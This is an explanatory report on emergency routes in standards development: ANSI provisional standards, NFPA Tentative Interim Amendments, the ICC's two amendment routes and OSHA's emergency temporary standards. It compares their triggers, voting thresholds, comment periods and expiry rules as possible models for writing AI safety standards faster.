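# Emergency routes in standards development and their use for AI safety standards

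## How consensus standards are made and what an emergency route leaves out

An emergency route is a procedure that lets a standards body issue or change a technical rule before completing its ordinary consensus steps, when waiting would leave people exposed to harm. Some bodies that write safety rules keep such a route for hazards discovered between regular editions. In 2025 and 2026, Europe and the United States tried or proposed faster ways of writing safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and existing emergency routes are an obvious model. Because an emergency route is mostly the ordinary procedure with parts removed, readers need to know what those parts do to understand it.

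### What a standard is and how it comes to bind

A technical standard is a published set of requirements or methods for a product, process or service. For example, standards specify how builders install sprinklers and which data format police forces use to exchange fingerprints. Most standards come from committees of manufacturers, users, testing laboratories, public agencies and other interested parties. The main international organisers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits developers and approves their texts as American National Standards, but writes none itself. According to a 2011 notice in the Federal Register, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a non-profit developer,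 had over 290 documents, more than 238 committees and about 7,200 volunteers.

Such a standard is voluntary until someone with power over its users adopts it. Federal agencies often base fire-safety regulations on NFPA codes and incorporate them "by reference", which gives the cited text legal force without reprinting it. The reference covers one approved edition, so a later amendment is not binding until the agency updates its rule. A buyer can write a standard into a purchase contract, which makes any departure a breach, and an insurer can make compliance a condition of coverage. A standards body can therefore finish an urgent text in weeks and still change nothing in practice if regulators, buyers and insurers do not adopt it.

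### The consensus procedure

ANSI (2025) sets the minimum requirements for every accredited American standards developer, and ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the 2025 text remains in force unchanged. The text centers on due process, which it defines as the right of anyone with a direct and material interest to state a position with reasons, have it considered, and appeal. ISO and IEC share a set of Directives that is broadly similar (ISO/IEC, 2026).

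A project begins with a proposal, which is checked to make sure that the work is needed and that nobody has already done it. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, an overview from a British initiative on AI standards, describes an acceptance process that tests whether a project meets, for example, a market need. Under ANSI's rules, the developer announces the project publicly. If anyone objects in writing within 30 days that it duplicates or conflicts with another American standard, the developer must bring the affected parties together within 90 days, before it opens the draft to public review. ISO/IEC also require at least four or five member countries, depending on the size of the committee, to nominate experts, as proof that people will do the work.

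Drafting by committee guards against the blind spots of a single author or firm. At ISO and IEC, a working group prepares a text, and the committee's national members then comment on it for 8 to 16 weeks. The chair decides whether there is consensus, defined as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but opponents cannot veto the text.

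Public comment reaches people who are not on the committee. Committee seats tend to go to organisations that can spare an engineer for several years, but an installer or a small manufacturer may be the one who knows that a requirement cannot work in practice. *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), the rule book of one accredited developer, a laboratory within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets a minimum comment period of 30 days if the full text of the change can be printed in ANSI's bulletin, 45 days if readers can get an electronic copy within a day of asking, and 60 days otherwise.

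The developer must then try to resolve each objection and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If the objector still disagrees, the developer must also tell them they can appeal. Unresolved objections and any substantive changes to the text go to the voting members, who may change their votes. Without this second ballot, a committee could learn of a serious flaw after the vote and not tell its members. NIST allows 30 days for it.

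The vote is meant to stop a text with little support from becoming a standard. ANSI's example of an acceptable threshold requires a majority of the committee to vote and at least two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, to approve. Both NIST and ISO/IEC disregard negative votes without reasons, so a member who wants to block a standard has to give reasons that others can examine.

An appeal is a remedy for unfair process, such as a committee's failure to consider a technical objection. At NIST, the appellant has 30 days to complain and the laboratory has 30 days to reply. If they cannot settle, three uninvolved people hear the case and decide within another 30 days. At least two of the three must be acceptable to each side. ANSI will not take a standard for approval until the developer's own appeals process has ended. ISO and IEC, by contrast, give national members eight weeks to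 appeal and let work on the draft continue in the meantime, up to and including the final vote.

### Who holds the votes

ANSI forbids any single interest category, organisation or individual from dominating standards development, because one industry could otherwise fill a committee and supply a two-thirds vote by itself. ANSI separately calls for balance. For safety standards, the criterion is that no interest category makes up more than one-third of the voting body. For other standards, no category may form a majority. Developers must consider at least three categories (producers, users and general interest) and may not invent categories to avoid the limit.

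ANSI describes these fractions as the historical criteria, and a developer can ask it to approve a different formula. A committee that falls out of balance has to seek new members, but its work does not automatically stop. No one tests for dominance unless an interested party alleges it in writing. Developers do still write the fractions into their own rules. AARST is an association that sets standards for radon gas in buildings, and under its *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026) no interest category should exceed one-third of a committee. NIST's laboratory uses 50 per cent for its biometric data standards, which are not safety standards.

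The stricter figure keeps any one group from deciding a vote alone. If a standard needs two-thirds of the vote, a group with one-third of the seats cannot pass it alone, and cannot block it if all the other members vote in favour. A group with half the seats could block any standard. An emergency panel small enough to meet at short notice may have too few seats to keep every group within the one-third limit, particularly in a field where a handful of companies employ most of the experts.

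### Ordinary timescales

NFPA revises its codes every three to five years. Each revision cycle takes about two years, and a new cycle begins twice a year. The Federal Register notice describes the steps using names that NFPA has since changed. The public had about 20 weeks to send proposals. The committee acted on them and needed two-thirds approval in a written ballot to publish its report, which was then open for comment for 60 days. A second ballot, also requiring two-thirds approval, was followed by seven weeks of review, a members' meeting to debate contested changes, and a final decision by the association's Standards Council. If a hazard is discovered just after an edition appears, the code could therefore leave it unaddressed until the next edition, three or more years later.

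ISO formerly offered several development tracks of different lengths. In May, ISO (2026) announced that a single time limit would replace them from 5 October 2026. Under this limit, a project must reach the approval stage within 36 months or the central office cancels it. A project for an International Standard can receive one extension of up to 12 months. The stages under the current Directives are as follows.

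| Stage | Period | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12-week ballot, or 8 if the chair so decides after consultation | Two-thirds of voting committee members, plus enough countries nominating experts |
| Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks of comment; the chair may omit the stage | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry draft | 12-week vote of all national bodies | Two-thirds of committee members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
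| Final draft | 6-week vote, unnecessary if the approved enquiry draft needs no technical change | Same as for the enquiry draft |
| Publication | Within 6 weeks | Correction of remaining errors |

The default ballots and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, about a quarter of the 36 months allowed. NFPA's three periods for public participation took up roughly 36 weeks of a two-year cycle. At NIST's laboratory, the notice, a 30-day search for voting members, a 45-day public review with a concurrent ballot, and a second ballot would take about four and a half months in total. Most of the time in a long project goes to drafting, waiting for meetings and arguing over the text. Shortening the comment period alone therefore saves only weeks, and a body that wants a rule within a month also has to find a faster way to produce the draft.

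### Four things that people confuse

Standards bodies have several ways of changing a text quickly, and most of them have nothing to do with emergencies.

The smallest change to a published standard is a correction. ISO and IEC issue one only for an error or ambiguity that was introduced inadvertently and could lead to incorrect or unsafe use. The central office decides in consultation with the committee's secretariat, without a ballot of national bodies. The Directives bar corrections that update outdated information, so a correction can fix a wrong decimal point in a pressure limit, but not a limit that was right by the knowledge of its day and now looks dangerous.

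An expedited route shortens the procedure for convenience, because the text is already mature or because a deadline is close, as with the European standards for the EU's AI Act. ISO's best-known example was "fast-track", which let a standard from elsewhere skip the early stages. Since October a new adoption process has taken its place, along with a similar arrangement in the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology. Under the new process, the committee votes for four weeks on whether to start, and two-thirds must agree. National bodies then vote for 12 weeks on the document as it stands, which saves time because someone else has already done the drafting. If comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption ends or the document goes through the ordinary procedure.

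ISO and IEC can also publish a publicly available specification, which is easier to approve than an International Standard, to meet what the Directives call an "urgent market need". It requires one eight-week ballot and a simple majority, and it may not conflict with an existing International Standard. The committee must convert or withdraw it within six years. The need can be purely commercial, and nobody has to show that anyone is in danger. For example, manufacturers who want a common connector before the holiday season could meet the test.

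An emergency route is instead used when waiting for a rule would expose people to harm. The main American forms are ANSI's provisional standards and NFPA's Tentative Interim Amendments. The result is still a general technical rule, written for everyone who makes or uses what it covers, and it is binding only where a law, a contract or a regulator makes it so.

A government emergency order is binding immediately, but it applies to a named party and requires a specific action, such as closing a plant or no longer selling a heater. An official can issue one within hours because doing so doesn't require knowing how to build a safe heater. For the same reason, the order gives other manufacturers little guidance on what to change. Governments may use an order as a temporary measure while engineers write the standard. Anyone judging a proposal for "emergency standards" should check whether it would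 create an order or a standard.

### The 60-day rule in trade law

World trade law sets its own minimum period for public comment on draft standards. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* includes a code of good practice for standards bodies. Member governments must make sure that central government bodies follow the code, and must take whatever reasonable measures they can to get private bodies to follow it too. The relevant paragraph, quoted in the legal scholar Ming Du's commentary *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, requires a body to give interested parties in WTO countries at least 60 days to comment on a draft before adopting the standard. The body may shorten that period where urgent problems of safety, health or environment arise or threaten to arise.

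American developers reconcile this with their 30- and 45-day reviews by allowing 60 days in total if an interested party in a WTO country requests it, subject to the same exception. The exception covers threatened problems as well as actual ones, so a standards body need not wait for an injury before using it. It permits a shorter comment period but does not provide for eliminating comment. Commercial urgency is not among its grounds, so a publicly available specification rushed out for the market could not rely on it.

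The treaty has a parallel rule for binding government regulations, with an exception that goes further. Governments must normally notify other members of a proposed regulation that may significantly affect trade and departs from international standards, then allow reasonable time for comments. In an urgent case they may skip these steps if they notify members immediately on adopting the regulation and take comments afterwards. A private standards body can adopt a standard before taking comments only if its own procedures provide for it.

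### What delay costs and what haste costs

People continue to use a product while a committee works through its stages, and some are injured during that time. The case for an emergency route rests on preventing these injuries, which ballot reports do not record. It is strongest when the hazard is severe, the remedy is already fairly clear and the next edition of the standard is far off.

A rushed draft contains more mistakes because fewer people have read it. These mistakes can be dangerous, as when a measure against one hazard creates another. They can also be hard to correct. The correction procedure at ISO and IEC is for errors such as misprints, so changing a misjudged requirement takes an amendment, which has to pass through the same stages as a revision.

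Haste also makes a standard less legitimate. A private standards body is not elected, and regulators who use its text rely heavily on affected parties having been heard. ISO/IEC treat consensus as necessary for standards to be widely accepted and used, and require enough time before the final vote to settle significant technical disagreements. A firm that learns of a costly requirement only after its competitors have voted on it has good reason to appeal or to lobby the regulator to ignore the standard.

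An emergency rule is worth its risks when the harm it prevents by taking effect months earlier outweighs the damage done, while it is in force, by a text worse than the full process would produce. The designer of an emergency route can limit how long that damage lasts by giving the rule an expiry date, as ANSI's provisional standards have. Expiry does less for fairness, because a manufacturer that rebuilt a production line to meet a temporary rule does not recover the money when the rule lapses.

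## Emergency procedures at private standards bodies, step by step

Three American organisations have written rules for acting between regular editions. ANSI lets an accredited developer issue a provisional standard after a short committee vote. NFPA can amend a code, but the amendment lasts only as long as the current edition. The International Code Council (ICC), which writes model building codes that many states and cities adopt, has one route through its Board and a slower one through its technical committees. The three set different tests of urgency and drop different parts of the consensus procedure.

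### ANSI's provisional standards

The rules for provisional standards are in Annex B of ANSI's document on ordinary due process. They cover new standards and amendments to existing ones. The annex is the default for developers whose own accredited procedures contain no alternative. A developer may use the annex only if all the circumstances listed there apply, and must otherwise take the ordinary route.

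The developer sends ANSI an announcement that identifies the standard and describes the circumstances that justify the emergency procedure. ANSI publishes it in its bulletin, *Standards Action*. The announcement must reach ANSI "in a timely manner", but the annex does not require publication before voting starts. The annex also suspends the usual rules on public review, so people outside the committee have no right to comment on the draft. The World Trade Organization's exception for urgent problems does not remove the right to comment entirely.

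The developer's regular voting committee, which ANSI calls the consensus body, makes the decision. The annex does not change the rules on balance, so a developer that already has a committee on the subject can use it, but one facing a hazard in a new field must assemble a balanced panel at short notice.

The ballot runs for the developer's usual minimum period or for a period of at least two weeks set by the committee. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, not counting abstentions. The annex has no minimum turnout, so on a committee of 20, two votes in favour and one against would be enough, unless the developer's own rules require more members to vote.

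The developer then circulates any comments that came with the ballots to the whole committee for at least a week, during which members may reply or change their votes. The developer does not have to try to resolve the comments. The ordinary procedure requires written answers, which take time but force someone to think about each alleged flaw. Under Annex B, a member who spots a mistake may have only a week to persuade enough colleagues to change their votes.

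The developer also does not have to offer an appeal. Someone harmed by the provisional text can ask for its withdrawal afterwards, through a procedure ANSI calls withdrawal for cause, but by then people may already be following the text.

Within five days of approving the text, the developer must notify ANSI and certify that it followed the annex. ANSI does not approve the text but examines the developer's records at the next scheduled audit, so the main outside check on the claim of urgency comes after the standard is published.

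A provisional standard has the letters "PS" after its number, and a provisional amendment has "PA". A provisional standard must include a notice that the developer will withdraw it within two years, and it may not carry ANSI's approval logo. Regulators and buyers deciding whether to rely on the standard can see from these labels that it has not been through public review.

The developer must start the ordinary procedure for the same text within 45 days of approving it. If that procedure produces consensus, the resulting American National Standard replaces the provisional one. If it fails, the developer must withdraw the provisional text at once. In any case, the provisional text lapses two years after its approval, so a committee cannot keep an emergency rule in force indefinitely by delaying the ordinary procedure.

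### The shortest calendar for a provisional standard

Suppose a developer has a finished draft on Monday 4 January 2027, and its committee has already agreed to a two-week ballot. The fastest calendar the annex allows is as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The developer sends its announcement to ANSI and opens the ballot |
| 18 January | The ballot closes, and the developer circulates the comments |
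| 25 January | The week for changing votes ends; with two-thirds still in favour, the committee approves the text |
| 30 January | Last day to notify ANSI |
| 11 March | Last day to start the ordinary procedure |
| 25 January 2029 | Latest date for withdrawal |

The whole decision takes 21 days, but the committee can approve the text after 14 if no ballot carries a comment, because there is then nothing to circulate. Neither figure includes drafting or the time a regulator needs to adopt the result.

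Two years is enough time for some developers to finish the ordinary procedure, but not for others. The NIST laboratory whose minimum periods add up to about four and a half months would have well over a year to spare. A developer with a two-year revision cycle like NFPA's that started on the last permitted day would finish in March 2029, about six weeks after the provisional text had lapsed, and no rule would be in force during those weeks.

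A dispute over duplication can use up more of the time, because the 30 days for raising it and the 90 days for meeting about it come before public review. If the announcement appeared on 11 March, public review might not open until early July 2027. The annex lets a developer publish the project announcement before issuing the provisional text, which would be wise for a developer with a slow revision cycle.

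### NFPA's Tentative Interim Amendments

NFPA's emergency route, the Tentative Interim Amendment, changes a code that already exists or is about to be published. According to NFPA News' *Comments Sought on Proposed Tentative Interim Amendments* (2013), the amendment is called tentative because it has not gone through the full procedure, and interim because it applies only between editions.

The proposer submits the exact wording, a technical justification and a statement of why the matter is an emergency. NFPA publishes the proposal for comment and sends it to the technical committee responsible for the code. Members vote separately on its technical merit and on its "emergency nature". Under the 2013 rules, the committee could recommend approval only if three-quarters of the voting members, as NFPA's regulations calculate it, voted in favour on each question. Where a correlating committee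 oversees several technical committees, it votes as well. The same test applied in September 2024, when EC&M's *NFPA Reveals Final CMP Ballot Results for TIA No. 1800* (2024) reported that a proposal to delete an exception from NFPA's electrical code had reached three-quarters on both questions.

On the second question, members choose from a lettered list of grounds, which includes errors or omissions that the regular revision overlooked, conflicts between provisions, previously unknown hazards, and changes that would lessen a known hazard. NFPA therefore uses "emergency" much more broadly than people do in everyday speech.

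The proposals that NFPA News printed in January 2013 show the range of problems that people submitted as emergencies. One proposal would have added missing units to a table of failure rates for pipes at liquefied natural gas plants. Its submitter wrote that without the units nobody could carry out the risk analysis for choosing a site. Another dealt with the health care code's requirement for an "audiovisual" nurse-call system in hospitals. Manufacturers took "audiovisual" to mean two-way voice communication, and the submitter feared that small rural hospitals would have to replace systems that used only a light and a tone. The submitter described the emergency as the cost to those hospitals if the federal government adopted the edition unchanged.

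A third proposal did start from a physical danger. Fire tests had shown that the zinc coating inside some metal conduits could make fire-resistant copper cables fail early. In September 2012 the testing organisation UL withdrew all its certifications for such cables. NFPA's standard for passenger rail systems still required certified cables, which no longer existed. The proposal replaced the certification with a test by an approved laboratory, in the type of conduit the installer would use. Its statement of emergency mentioned the burden on projects already in design or construction, but not the risk of a cable failing in a fire.

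The order of comment and voting at NFPA has varied. In 2013 NFPA said the committee would consider public comments before it voted. For a 2023 proposal, members voted first and NFPA sent them the comments afterwards. In 2026 the public had until 5 March to comment on a proposed change to storage rules for flammable liquids, according to HFM Magazine's *NFPA weekly update*, and the committee's ballot passed on 9 March, as HFM Magazine later reported. An early vote saves time if nobody objects, but members then take a position before they hear from the people who must apply the rule.

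The committee only makes a recommendation, and NFPA's Standards Council decides whether to issue the amendment after reviewing the ballots, comments and any other submissions. In 2013 an objector had five days from the notice of the ballot results to file an appeal. Because the Council decides at its meetings, an amendment that just misses one may have to wait for the next.

The Council normally leaves a short gap before an amendment takes effect. A group of amendments it issued on 25 August 2023 took effect on 14 September. An amendment to NFPA 1, the Fire Code, issued on 15 April 2026 took effect on 5 May, according to HFM Magazine. The gap was 20 days both times. Regulators still have to adopt the change separately.

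The amendment then automatically becomes a proposal for the next edition, and the committee must reconsider it through the full procedure. It has no fixed time limit. Because editions are three to five years apart, an amendment issued soon after an edition is published can last longer than an ANSI provisional standard.

### TIA 1711 and the battery-storage rules

Proposed amendment No. 1711 is an example of using the route when the emergency is mainly a scheduling problem. It concerned Chapter 52 of the Fire Code, which covers energy storage systems such as large batteries. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *NFPA 1 Fire Code Prepares for On-Site Meetings*, the code is part of the regulatory requirements in eight states, and several others refer to it.

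Much of Chapter 52 is copied from NFPA 855, a separate standard for installing energy storage. NFPA's policy is that copied passages should come from the latest edition of their source. The draft 2024 Fire Code still had text from the 2020 edition of NFPA 855, although a 2023 edition was on its way. The amendment replaced the old passages and corrected dozens of cross-references.

Joe Yee, an NFPA committee administrator, sent the ballot to the committee on 19 May 2023. *NFPA 1 Proposed Tentative Interim Amendment (TIA) No. 1711* (Yee, 2023) gave members 14 days to vote, until 2 June. The public had until 12 July to comment, 40 days after the committee's deadline. NFPA would then circulate the comments to the committee, and the Standards Council would make the decision.

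On 25 August, the Council issued a neighbouring amendment that updated the Fire Code's extracts on kitchen extinguishing systems. NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2023) records that it took effect on 14 September and went into the 2024 edition before printing. On the same timetable, No. 1711 would have taken 98 days from ballot memo to issue and 118 days to take effect. This is far quicker than a two-year revision, but more than five times as long as the shortest ANSI calendar.

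The stated ground was that the code contained "an error or an omission that was overlooked during the regular revision process", but the explanation printed below it describes a mismatch between two revision schedules rather than an oversight. The corresponding draft of NFPA 855 was not yet available when the Fire Code committee held its second-draft meeting, so the updates waited until it appeared and were then made through the emergency route.

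NFPA had done the same thing before. In August 2020 the Council issued an amendment to update the Fire Code's extracts from NFPA 101, and NFPA later sent the text back to the committee for the next revision. In 2023 at least one other amendment of this kind, which updated extracts from NFPA 25, accompanied the kitchen amendment. NFPA (2024) returned the NFPA 25 amendment to its committee for reconsideration. Updates that recur from one edition to the next are routine maintenance, and NFPA could instead give extracts their own procedure or align the standards' revision schedules.

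There is still a fair case for what NFPA did. Without the amendment, a building owner could have faced two current NFPA documents with different rules for the same battery. The new passages also came from NFPA 855's own consensus procedure, where committee members and the public had already had a chance to find mistakes, so the risk of a hasty error was much lower than with newly written text.

But some of the changes were substantive. The old text let a local official require trained staff on site if a damaged battery might ignite again, and their duties included putting out fires. The new text calls them hazard support personnel and expands their list of duties from four to nine. An explanatory note adds that they are not expected to fight fires, though they may if they have the training. Another note lets the official consider remote monitoring when deciding how much on-site monitoring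 a battery needs. Fire chiefs might reasonably want to comment on these changes, but they would have little reason to look for them under a label such as "update of extracts".

The people behind the proposal also knew the committee well. Robert Davidson, a consultant, submitted it, and Michael Snyder agreed in writing to let NFPA process it. An agenda from NFPA (2021) lists Snyder as chair and Davidson as reporting for the committee's task group on extracts, and minutes from NFPA (2024) show that Snyder was still chair the following February. The committee was therefore judging the urgency of a job that was part of its own work. This is not improper, since the people who maintain a text are usually the first to notice that it is out of date.

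The Council also issued amendments to NFPA 855 itself on the day it dealt with the kitchen extracts. One changed the spacing between individual storage units, according to NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2023), and NFPA records another on rooftop installations. NFPA has also used the procedure to address sprinkler antifreeze that could feed a fire. All these amendments have the same label, so a regulator has to read each statement of emergency to find out which ones deserve immediate attention.

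### The International Code Council's two routes

ICC started with a much narrower route. Its code development policy, *CP#28-05* (2005), lets the Board take emergency action only for an "immediate threat to health and safety" that cannot wait for the normal schedule. The Codes and Standards Council, an internal oversight body, reviews each request and sends it to the Board with a recommendation. The Board can then adopt an amendment by a vote of two-thirds of its members.

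ICC must notify its members within ten days and publish the amendment, with reasons, as soon as practicable. At the next annual business meeting, the representatives of government members and the honorary members vote on whether to ratify it, by a majority of those present and voting. These two groups also have the final say over the codes in the ordinary procedure, and the policy treats this as a core principle of the organisation. The policy does not specify what happens if they do not ratify the amendment, or whether builders who followed it in the meantime would have any protection.

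The policy does not provide for public comment on a Board amendment. It also sets no expiry date, so once members have ratified the text, the emergency rules do not require a committee to revisit it. The amendment does not apply retroactively, and each state or city decides through its own process whether to adopt it.

ICC's Industry Advisory Committee thought this route covered too few cases. In ICC's *Temporary Interim Amendment (TIA) Proposal*, the committee noted that ICC had moved to a single code cycle every three years, so publishing a correction could now take up to six years, depending on when someone noticed the mistake. ICC could issue an erratum only for errors its own staff had made in processing. If a proposer swapped two numbers in a table and the code committee approved the error, ICC could not correct it between cycles unless it posed an immediate threat.

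A five-person task group therefore proposed a route for matters of a "critical nature", initially modelled on NFPA's, and presented a draft in March 2010. After comments from the steel industry's trade association, the advisory committee approved a second draft and sent it to the Board. The Board made the proposal part of a larger review of the code process, and nobody acted on it for years. By the committee's account, it got lost in that review.

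The committee tried again in October 2017. The 2010 version would have merged the Board's emergency power into the new procedure, but the Board had indicated that it wanted to keep its authority to act alone. The new draft left that power in place. It also dropped a review by the committees that govern ICC's membership councils, which its drafters now thought unnecessary. Members at the meeting unanimously accepted an amended text and passed it on for wider comment.

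ICC eventually adopted most of it. The January 2019 version of the policy contains a procedure for Interim Critical Amendments alongside the Board's emergency route. An amendment qualifies if it corrects an overlooked error or omission, resolves a conflict within or between ICC codes, or mitigates a previously unknown hazard.

Anyone may propose an emergency change to a code, with written support from at least two members of the responsible code committee. The Codes and Standards Council has 45 days to decide whether the matter appears critical enough to proceed. The code committee then has 30 days to vote separately on the proposal's technical merit and on its critical nature, and each question needs three-quarters of the votes cast. Abstentions and negative votes without reasons do not count. The votes in favour must also come from at least half of everyone entitled to vote, which prevents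 a few members from changing a code when the rest don't vote. On a committee of 20, ten votes in favour and three against would pass, but nine in favour and none against would fail.

If the proposal passes, ICC publishes it for at least 30 days of public comment. The committee gets another 30 days to read the comments and change its votes. At its next meeting, the Codes and Standards Council can approve the amendment by two-thirds of the votes cast, and it takes effect 30 days later. The amendment stays in a document separate from the printed code and automatically becomes a proposal in the next code cycle. These fixed periods add up to 120 days, not counting the preliminary review and the wait for a meeting.

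The industry draft gave the preliminary review to a senior member of staff and the final vote to the Board. In the adopted version, ICC gave both to the Codes and Standards Council, leaving the Board free to hear appeals. ICC has also revised its general appeals policy, which limits code appeals to questions of process and procedure and gives an Appeals Board the final decision.

The online form for requesting an amendment blurs the distinction that took so long to establish. ICC offers both routes on the form, but its definition of "critical nature" requires the issue to also be an immediate threat to health and safety. Someone who has found two swapped numbers in a table could give up at this point, although the 2019 policy covers that case. An organisation that writes a careful trigger should check that its forms and guidance repeat it accurately.

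### The routes compared

| | ANSI provisional standard | NFPA interim amendment | ICC Board emergency action | ICC Interim Critical Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | All of Annex B's circumstances together | "Emergency nature", on grounds that include error or omission | Immediate threat to health and safety | Error or omission, conflict, or previously unknown hazard |
| Who decides | The developer's voting committee | Standards Council, after a committee vote | Board, then members | Codes and Standards Council, after committee approval |
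| Vote | Two-thirds of votes cast | Three-quarters of the committee on merit, and the same on urgency | Two-thirds of the Board; later a majority of eligible members voting | Three-quarters of committee votes on each question, from at least half the committee; then two-thirds of Council votes |
| Public comment | None required | Yes; until 12 July 2023 for TIA 1711 | None required | At least 30 days |
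| Appeal | None required; withdrawal for cause afterwards | Within five days of the ballot notice (2013 rules) | None specified | To the Board (2019 policy) |
| Expiry | Two years at most | Next edition | No fixed date | Returns as a proposal in the next code cycle |
| Time from ballot to effect | 3 weeks at the fastest | About 17 weeks on the August 2023 timetable | No minimum | About 17 weeks, plus the wait for a Council meeting |

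### Narrow and wide triggers

A narrow trigger mainly protects against people who want to avoid the ordinary procedure. A manufacturer who expects to lose a public debate has a strong incentive to call a proposal urgent, but a commercial grievance is hard to present as an "immediate threat to health and safety". A narrow trigger also keeps the emergency label informative. If an organisation issues emergency amendments only when people are in danger, a fire marshal who sees one knows to read it that day.

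The industry committee's swapped numbers are the best argument for a wider trigger. A wrong figure in a safety table may hurt nobody this month but still lead engineers to design hundreds of buildings badly over six years. That is hard to call an immediate threat, yet waiting for the next edition to fix it would be foolish. A body whose emergency route covers only immediate threats has to either leave the error in place or stretch the meaning of "immediate". If it stretches the word once for a good reason, others will ask it to do so again.

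The industry committee wrote that NFPA's wide emergency route had a long history of working as intended without abuse, but the committee was arguing for a similar route. TIA 1711 suggests a milder problem than abuse. Because a wide route is convenient, the staff and committees who maintain a code come to rely on it for ordinary upkeep. Each use may be sensible, but together they lead people to assume that an emergency amendment is probably routine cleanup.

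An emergency procedure can reasonably have a wider trigger if it keeps more safeguards. ANSI's annex removes public comment, the duty to answer objections and the appeal, so it is reasonable for it to require several conditions at once. ICC's Board can act without public comment, so the threat must be immediate. The Interim Critical Amendment has a wide trigger, but it keeps public comment, several committee votes and an appeal. ICC's two routes therefore seem a better model than a single procedure for both misprints and threats to life. They would be better still if the two kinds of amendment had names that regulators would not confuse.

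### Voting on urgency separately from merit

Committees at NFPA and ICC vote on urgency separately from merit. Otherwise, a text would tend to pass as an emergency simply because members liked it. A member who supports a change but sees no harm in waiting for the next edition can vote yes on merit and no on urgency. If enough members do this, the text goes to the ordinary procedure without the committee having rejected its content.

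The separate vote works only if members seriously consider whether the matter is an emergency. People who want a change soon are likely to find it urgent, and NFPA's ballot requires little justification from them. For TIA 1711, a member who agreed that the matter was an emergency only had to enter the letter of a listed ground. The record would show which ground members had picked but not why a scheduling gap counted as an oversight. Explaining the harm from waiting in one sentence would have taken each member a minute and given the Standards Council something to examine.

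ICC also requires its Codes and Standards Council to find that a proposal appears critical before the code committee votes. Council members have not spent months drafting the text, so they may find it easier to say that it can wait. The check can take up to 45 days, more than twice the length of the fastest ANSI procedure. A body that has to act within weeks could use a shorter check, for example by giving two or three people from outside the committee 48 hours to decide.

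The three-quarters vote that NFPA and ICC require can let a single interest group block an emergency proposal. ANSI's usual one-third limit allows at most ten manufacturers on a safety committee of 30. If all ten vote against a proposal and everyone else votes for it, it gets exactly two-thirds, which is enough for an ANSI provisional standard but not for NFPA or ICC. Under the three-quarters rule, eight manufacturers would be enough to stop it, and they could do so on the urgency question alone, without having to argue that the safety measure is wrong.

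In a field with many independent interests, a high voting threshold is a sensible way to limit unnecessary emergency rules. But if the firms that would bear the cost of a rule hold more than a quarter of the votes, a three-quarters threshold lets them delay it even when nearly everyone else considers it urgent. A standards body could keep the three-quarters threshold for technical merit and require only two-thirds on urgency, or leave the urgency decision to people who have no stake in the product.

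## Emergency rules that bind by law

Unlike the emergency texts of ANSI, NFPA and ICC, some American emergency rules are compulsory, and a firm that ignores one can face a penalty. Congress has therefore made them subject to checks that a voluntary standard does not need. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency, can issue a workplace rule first and defend it in court afterwards. Stock exchanges and FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for brokers and the model for a proposed AI standards body, write their own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can halt a rule already in force. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the power grid, but needs a federal regulator's approval before they bind anyone in the United States.

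### OSHA's emergency temporary standards

OSHA's ordinary rules take years to complete. The Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022) cites a federal audit of 59 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. These took an average of 93 months from the start of formal work to the final rule, including 39 months after OSHA published its proposal.

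Section 6(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issue an emergency temporary standard without prior notice, public comment or a hearing. The standard takes effect when it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. OSHA must first determine that employees face "grave danger" from toxic or physically harmful substances or agents, or from new hazards, and that the emergency standard is necessary to protect them. It must also publish its reasons.

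OSHA alone decides whether to act. Anyone may petition for a standard, but the agency does not have to reply. In 2020 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked for an emergency standard on COVID-19, and the Trump administration refused.

Publication also starts the ordinary procedure, with the emergency text as the proposal. OSHA must issue a permanent standard within six months. The Act does not make clear whether the emergency rule stays in force if OSHA misses that deadline.

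### What "grave danger" and "necessary" have meant

Congress did not define "grave danger", and the Congressional Research Service found no clear definition in the court decisions either. The fullest discussion came in a case about asbestos. In November 1983 OSHA used an emergency standard to lower the limit on workers' asbestos exposure. It estimated that six more months of exposure at the old limit would eventually kill 80 workers.

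A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, agreed that the gravity of a danger was a policy question for OSHA. But it found too little support for the figure of 80 deaths and blocked the rule. It also held that OSHA had not shown that the rule was necessary, because an existing standard required respirators. OSHA argued that it could not enforce the respirator standard without measurements showing very high levels of asbestos. The judges replied that fear of losing an enforcement case did not justify an emergency rule, which they called "the most dramatic weapon in OSHA's enforcement arsenal".

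This way of counting makes it difficult to use an emergency rule against slow-acting hazards. Because the rule lasts only six months, a mistake does less damage, but OSHA can claim credit only for preventing the harm that six months of exposure would do. For a disease that takes decades to develop, that is a small part of the total, and OSHA has to estimate it from uncertain data.

The necessity test was also an obstacle after two unions asked in 2006 for an emergency standard on diacetyl, an artificial butter flavouring that researchers had linked to a severe lung disease in workers. OSHA later told federal auditors that it might have been able to show grave danger. But food companies were already reducing or removing the chemical, which made necessity harder to prove. An industry can therefore avoid a compulsory rule by acting voluntarily. If every company acts, the rule would add little,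 but workers at the slowest companies may remain exposed.

### The court record

OSHA had issued 11 emergency standards by March 2022. The Congressional Research Service lists them with their outcomes in court, which include stays (orders suspending a rule while a case continues).

| Year | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Asbestos | No challenge |
| 1973 | Organophosphorus pesticides | Court struck down the rule |
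| 1973 | Fourteen carcinogens | Court upheld the rule for 12 and struck it down for two |
| 1974 | Vinyl chloride | No challenge |
| 1976 | Diving operations | Court granted a stay |
| 1977 | Benzene | Court granted a stay |
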